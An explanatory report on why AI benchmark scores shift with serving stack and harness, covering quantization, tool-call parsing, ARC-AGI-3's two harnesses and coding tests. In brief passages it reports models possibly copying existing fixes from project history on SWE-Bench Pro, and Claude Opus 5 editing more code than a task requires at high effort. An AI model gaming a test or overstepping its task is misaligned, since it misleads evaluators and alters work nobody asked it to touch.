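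The format scores are harder to interpret. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results on vLLM, a widely used inference engine. The first try produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on the official service. vLLM had dropped the part of the template that signals the model to begin its reply, inserted stray code into some prompts, and rejected calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected form. Repairs raised the number of valid calls to 1,007, but 24% of all calls were still invalid, often because the model had called a tool that wasn't available. Moonshot's service has a filter that makes such calls impossible. Six entries in Moonshot's full table have format scores of 72 to 76%, and they probably lacked the filter. If so, their weights may be sound, and the official 100% reflects the model and the filter together.

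### One test on unequal local machines

A laboratory that spreads a test over whatever computers it owns may also end up running compressed versions of a model on some of them. A model with 30 billion weights takes about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, so only a compressed version fits comfortably on a machine with 32 gigabytes. Compression to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, and the rounding errors are the same on every run. The person running the test may not have chosen this compression, since Ollama defaults to about 4 bits for the models studied in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026).

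A smaller machine is often slower as well. At 20 tokens a second, a 32,000-token answer takes 27 minutes, which exceeds the default 10-minute timeout in Epoch AI's runs. The score then partly measures the hardware, as it does with time limits on coding tasks.

Limits on answer length do similar harm without producing an error message. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models on machines with 32, 96 and 512 gigabytes of graphics memory and recalculated the scores from finished answers only. For example, if a model scores 70% and the limit cuts off 6% of its answers, the recalculated score is 70/0.94, or 74.5%. Scores with extended reasoning rose by a median of 3.5 to 5.9 points, depending on the machine, and scores without it by 0.6 to 2.2. These gains are upper estimates of the limit's effect, because the hardest questions tend to need the longest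 answers, but a tight limit still favours models that write less.

Test software can also record a score for a model that never ran. When Tang and Zheng included a list of tools in their requests, the engine Ollama rejected the requests for two model families, Phi-3 and Gemma-3. The test software saved the error message as the model's response, so a simple count would have given these models 0%. Another engine, llama.cpp, accepted the same requests with the same weights. When the researchers described the tools in the prompt instead, Gemma-3-4B made a valid call in every turn it completed.

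Changing how the tools were listed reversed the ranking of two models. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2.5-Coder-3B by 60% to 23% with the standard tool list, but lost by 44% to 84% when the tools were described in the prompt. Each figure comes from only eight episodes, so the sizes of the gaps are very uncertain.

### What repeated runs can and cannot remove

Suppose model A is truly 1 point better than model B, but A runs on a machine that lowers its score by 3 points. On average, B will lead by 2. If each run has a standard deviation of 2 points, one run of each model gives a gap with a standard error of 2.8 points, and a careful reader draws no conclusion. With 16 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.7 and B's lead looks highly significant. Repeating the runs reduces the random error but not the error caused by the machine, so the wrong ranking becomes more convincing.

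Running both models on the same machine helps the comparison only if a fault in the setup affects them equally. Ollama's default settings lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 10 points and barely changed Qwen's, which widened Qwen's lead from 6.6 points to 16.5.

Large leads usually hold when the engine changes. In Pape and colleagues' study, the models kept the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was a close pair on GPQA. Qwen3 4B led DeepSeek by 71 questions to 66 on the reference engine but trailed by 70 to 71 on another. Neither gap is significant on 198 questions.

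Repeating a test at temperature zero may not even remove the effect of rounding. Most of the combinations Pape and colleagues tested gave exactly the same score in all twelve runs, though the score on another engine could differ by several points. The repeats on each engine in effect reused one random draw, whereas repeats at a normal temperature give new ones.

The largest models in Pape and colleagues' study had 30 billion weights, and the two comparisons of chips used smaller models, so the effects on the leading models could be larger or smaller. Outsiders cannot choose the chip or batch size for a commercial model, so they can only repeat the test and treat small gaps with suspicion.

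### A protocol for several machines

1. Use the same weights file, precision, engine version, chat template and sampling settings everywhere. If the smallest machine needs compressed weights, compress them on every machine or leave that one out. Set the length and time limits so that the slowest machine finishes nearly every answer.
2. Before generating anything, compare the exact sequence of tokens that each machine feeds to the model. The sequences should be identical. This costs almost nothing and would have caught Ollama's extra marker, the changing date and vLLM's broken prompts.
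3. With a rented model, name one provider and turn off automatic switching. This isn't a complete cure. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight models label political sentences 100 times each at temperature zero. For five of the models, most of the variation arose within single providers.
4. Run one reference model on about 50 shared items on every machine. Include some long answers, some long prompts and, if the test uses them, some tool calls. With eight attempts at each item, two machines must differ by about 6 points to reach conventional significance, and with 32 attempts by about 3, if the model's chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1.
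5. Give every model the same items on the same machines, and rotate blocks of items among the machines as CyclicJudge rotates questions among judges. A machine that lowers every model's score equally then cannot change the ranking.
6. Repeat the whole test at the temperature the developer recommends. On 200 items with evenly spread chances, luck between runs has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points for one run, 1.4 for the average of four and 0.7 for sixteen. Epoch AI gives 8 to 32 runs as usual for GPQA-Diamond.
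7. For every request, record the machine or provider, the time, the settings, the full response, its length and why it ended. Count refused, empty, timed-out and cut-off responses separately from wrong answers, and rerun those that failed because of the equipment.
8. Run the shared items again at the end. Services change without notice, and Scale AI found that identical tests scored by AI judges could shift by 10 to 15% from one day to the next.

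The shared items should include long problems because short ones can miss compression damage. To detect this damage, Moonshot AI's 2026 verifier, introduced in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, uses AIME 2025 with answers of up to 98,304 tokens. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a small laboratory may prefer to use only the long problems and the tool calls.

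If a machine fails the check, subtracting the difference from its scores is risky, because the same fault can lower one model's score by 10 points and not affect another's. Finding the cause and rerunning the affected items is safer.

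## ARC-AGI-3: how the test setup changes the ranking

A model's test score can change greatly with its harness, the software around the model during the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released as a test in March 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### Games without instructions

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 environments, each a small turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers also left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help.

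In the environment s5i5, clicking certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured parts of the scene. A player has to discover this by trying things, work out what completes the level, and then plan the moves. GPT-6 Astra kept notes on this game in its own shorthand, recording each part's length and each control's coordinates.

Ten members of the public tried each environment, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. People can solve 100% of the environments in this sense, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored about 48% on the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 other environments that it does not publish.

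### How the score works

The score measures how few actions a system needs. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed that level. A level's score cannot exceed 115%, and a level the system doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a five-level environment, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth has a weight of 5/15. The environment's score cannot exceed 100%, and the test score is the average over all environments.

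Suppose the human figure is 20 actions for every level, and a system completes the first three of five levels in 20, 40 and 80 actions. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%. Although it completed more than half of the levels, its score for the environment is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/15, or about 11%.

This rule keeps weak systems' scores close together near zero. A system that matched people on the first level of every five-level environment and then got stuck would score only 6.7%. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. If every environment had five levels, solving the first level of one environment as efficiently as people do would add 0.12 points, so the 0.40-point gap between first and last place equals three or four such levels.

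The rule also stops separating systems once they use fewer actions than people. With the better harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A later model could use half as many actions as Astra and score almost no higher. Raw action counts might still separate such models.

### From the floor to the ceiling in six months

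ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The standard harness is minimal and the same for every model, and the Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each developer built for its own models. The table gives each model's best published score on the unpublished environments. The two standard scores for November come from Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, and the others come from ARC Prize.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
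|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable's second figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that doesn't name the harness. That figure is so far above 79% that it almost certainly comes from an adapted run. If so, which model ranks first depends on the harness, since Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 8.7 points on the standard harness and trails it by 2.3 on the adapted one.

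Neither lead establishes which of these two models is better. With 55 environments, the standard error of the 8.7-point gap could be as large as 8 points, though comparing the models environment by environment would probably reduce it. The 2.3-point gap is only slightly more than one environment can add to a model's score. ARC Prize also runs each test only once. The effect of the harness on each model, however, is much too large to be chance.

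Further down the list, ARC-AGI-3 separates two models that scored about the same on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The list doesn't show which harness each model used, so differences in harness may also explain some of the gap.

ARC Prize has changed even the standard harness. When it tested Opus 4.8 in June, it reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, as it explained in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Because of the cost, it did not retest six earlier models, so the first rows of the table are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

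### What the adapted harness changed

Reasoning models think in hidden text before they reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticizes the standard harness for discarding this text after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

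OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarised old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens as before.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with and without these features at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs:

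| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

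Reasoning effort greatly affected scores on the standard harness but made almost no difference on the adapted one. A model that loses its reasoning after each turn has to redo it, so a larger reasoning allowance per turn helps. Surprisingly, the model scored almost 18 points higher with reasoning turned off than at low effort, possibly because it then reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

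With one exception, higher effort also made the runs cheaper on both harnesses, probably because a model that reasons more needs fewer turns. All twelve runs cost more than $10,000, the most that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for one run. If ARC Prize holds other developers to that limit, the comparison is unequal. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort because time was short, so Opus 5 had one chance at a good score, compared with six for Astra.

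### The case for each harness

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles a new problem, not how much work engineers put into preparing it. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public environments, then tried those harnesses on the rest. A special harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the score stayed at 0%. A lead earned with such a harness may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would perform on an unfamiliar task.

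That argument is strong against harnesses built for particular games, but weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no strategy and are part of ChatGPT. ARC Prize also aims to test people and AI systems the same way, and the human testers could remember their thinking from earlier moves.

A common harness can also suit one developer's models better than another's. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that put it at a disadvantage. The November scores don't settle this, because although GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points from the adapted harness and Fable probably gained 19, Fable could have gained at most 21.

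A harness fitted to each model has the opposite weakness, because a higher score may come from better memory software rather than the model. NVIDIA reports that its agent system raised Opus 5's score on the public environments from about 30% to 100%. ARC Prize does not accept public scores as a measure of progress, and has released a program that scores 100% on the public environments by replaying people's moves.

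The standard harness is best for comparing how models perform when they all have the same simple tools and must decide for themselves what to write down. The adapted harness is best for finding out what a developer's whole system can do, which matters more to a customer or to someone checking whether a model has become dangerous. ARC Prize now reports both. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the use of Astra's 99.9% as a headline figure. That score came from the adapted harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the standard one, so the gap between them reflects different harnesses as well as different models. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still an impressive rise.

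### Smaller effects on coding tests

On coding tests, changing the harness usually moves scores by less. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the plain Terminus-2 harness with OpenAI's Codex and adds the scores that the developers published. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety.)

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |
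| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points on the common harness, a statistically significant gap. In the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 leads by 4 points, just short of statistical significance. CAIS also hid the project history and blocked GitHub. The developers may not have done so, and part of the reversal could come from models copying existing fixes in the developers' tests. The two smaller OpenAI models gained the most from Codex, at 12 and 15 points.

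A developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 did 5 points better in Codex than in Terminus-2, and Claude Fable 5 did 3 points better in Claude Code. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.3% in Google's Gemini CLI and 74.4% in Terminus-2.

METR (2026) checked two models on its time-horizon tasks and found that running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code or GPT-5 in Codex made no significant difference. When it resampled the tasks, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in 14.5%. METR suggests that these products show no clear advantage because their makers designed them for use with a person checking in. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

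The research centre imec reached a similar conclusion in *Does your harness matter more than your model?* Imec ran two open models in three harnesses on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and every combination solved 28 to 33 of them. With so few tasks, two independent scores must differ by about 17 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed effects as large as those CAIS found. Costs differed more clearly, with GLM-5.3-Flash finishing the set for $22.80 in Codex and about $45 in each of the other two harnesses.

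Memory may explain why the effect is so much larger on ARC-AGI-3. A coding agent can reread the work it has saved in files, but a player who forgets how a game works has to figure it out again.

### When more reasoning lowers the score

FrontierCode, a test from the AI company Cognition, shows that a higher effort setting can also hurt performance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of open-source projects. The test measures whether a maintainer would accept the model's code, not only whether the code works. A solution scores zero if it breaks any essential requirement, and these requirements can include leaving unrelated code alone.

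Cognition runs every model five times at each effort setting and publishes the average for the best setting. According to LLM Reference, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did best at medium effort, scoring 53.4% on the 100 hardest tasks. The developer reportedly explained that at higher effort the model changes more than the task requires, so a correct fix can still score zero.

This may depend on the instructions. Latitude, a software company, found the opposite in its own test, where more effort led to more restraint. Latitude suspects this happened because its prompt told the model to change as little as possible.

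Comparing models at their best settings is partly fair, because no single setting suits every model, but it also rewards luck. If a model were equally good at five settings, and chance moved each setting's average by about 2 points, the best of the five would typically be about 2 points too high. A model with only one setting would get no such bonus. LLM Reference lists the leaders on version 1.1 of FrontierCode as Opus 5.5 at medium effort with 54.6%, Opus 5 at medium with 53.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at maximum with 53.3%. The 1.3-point spread among them is smaller than the likely bonus from picking the best setting. The harness also varies between models, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes.
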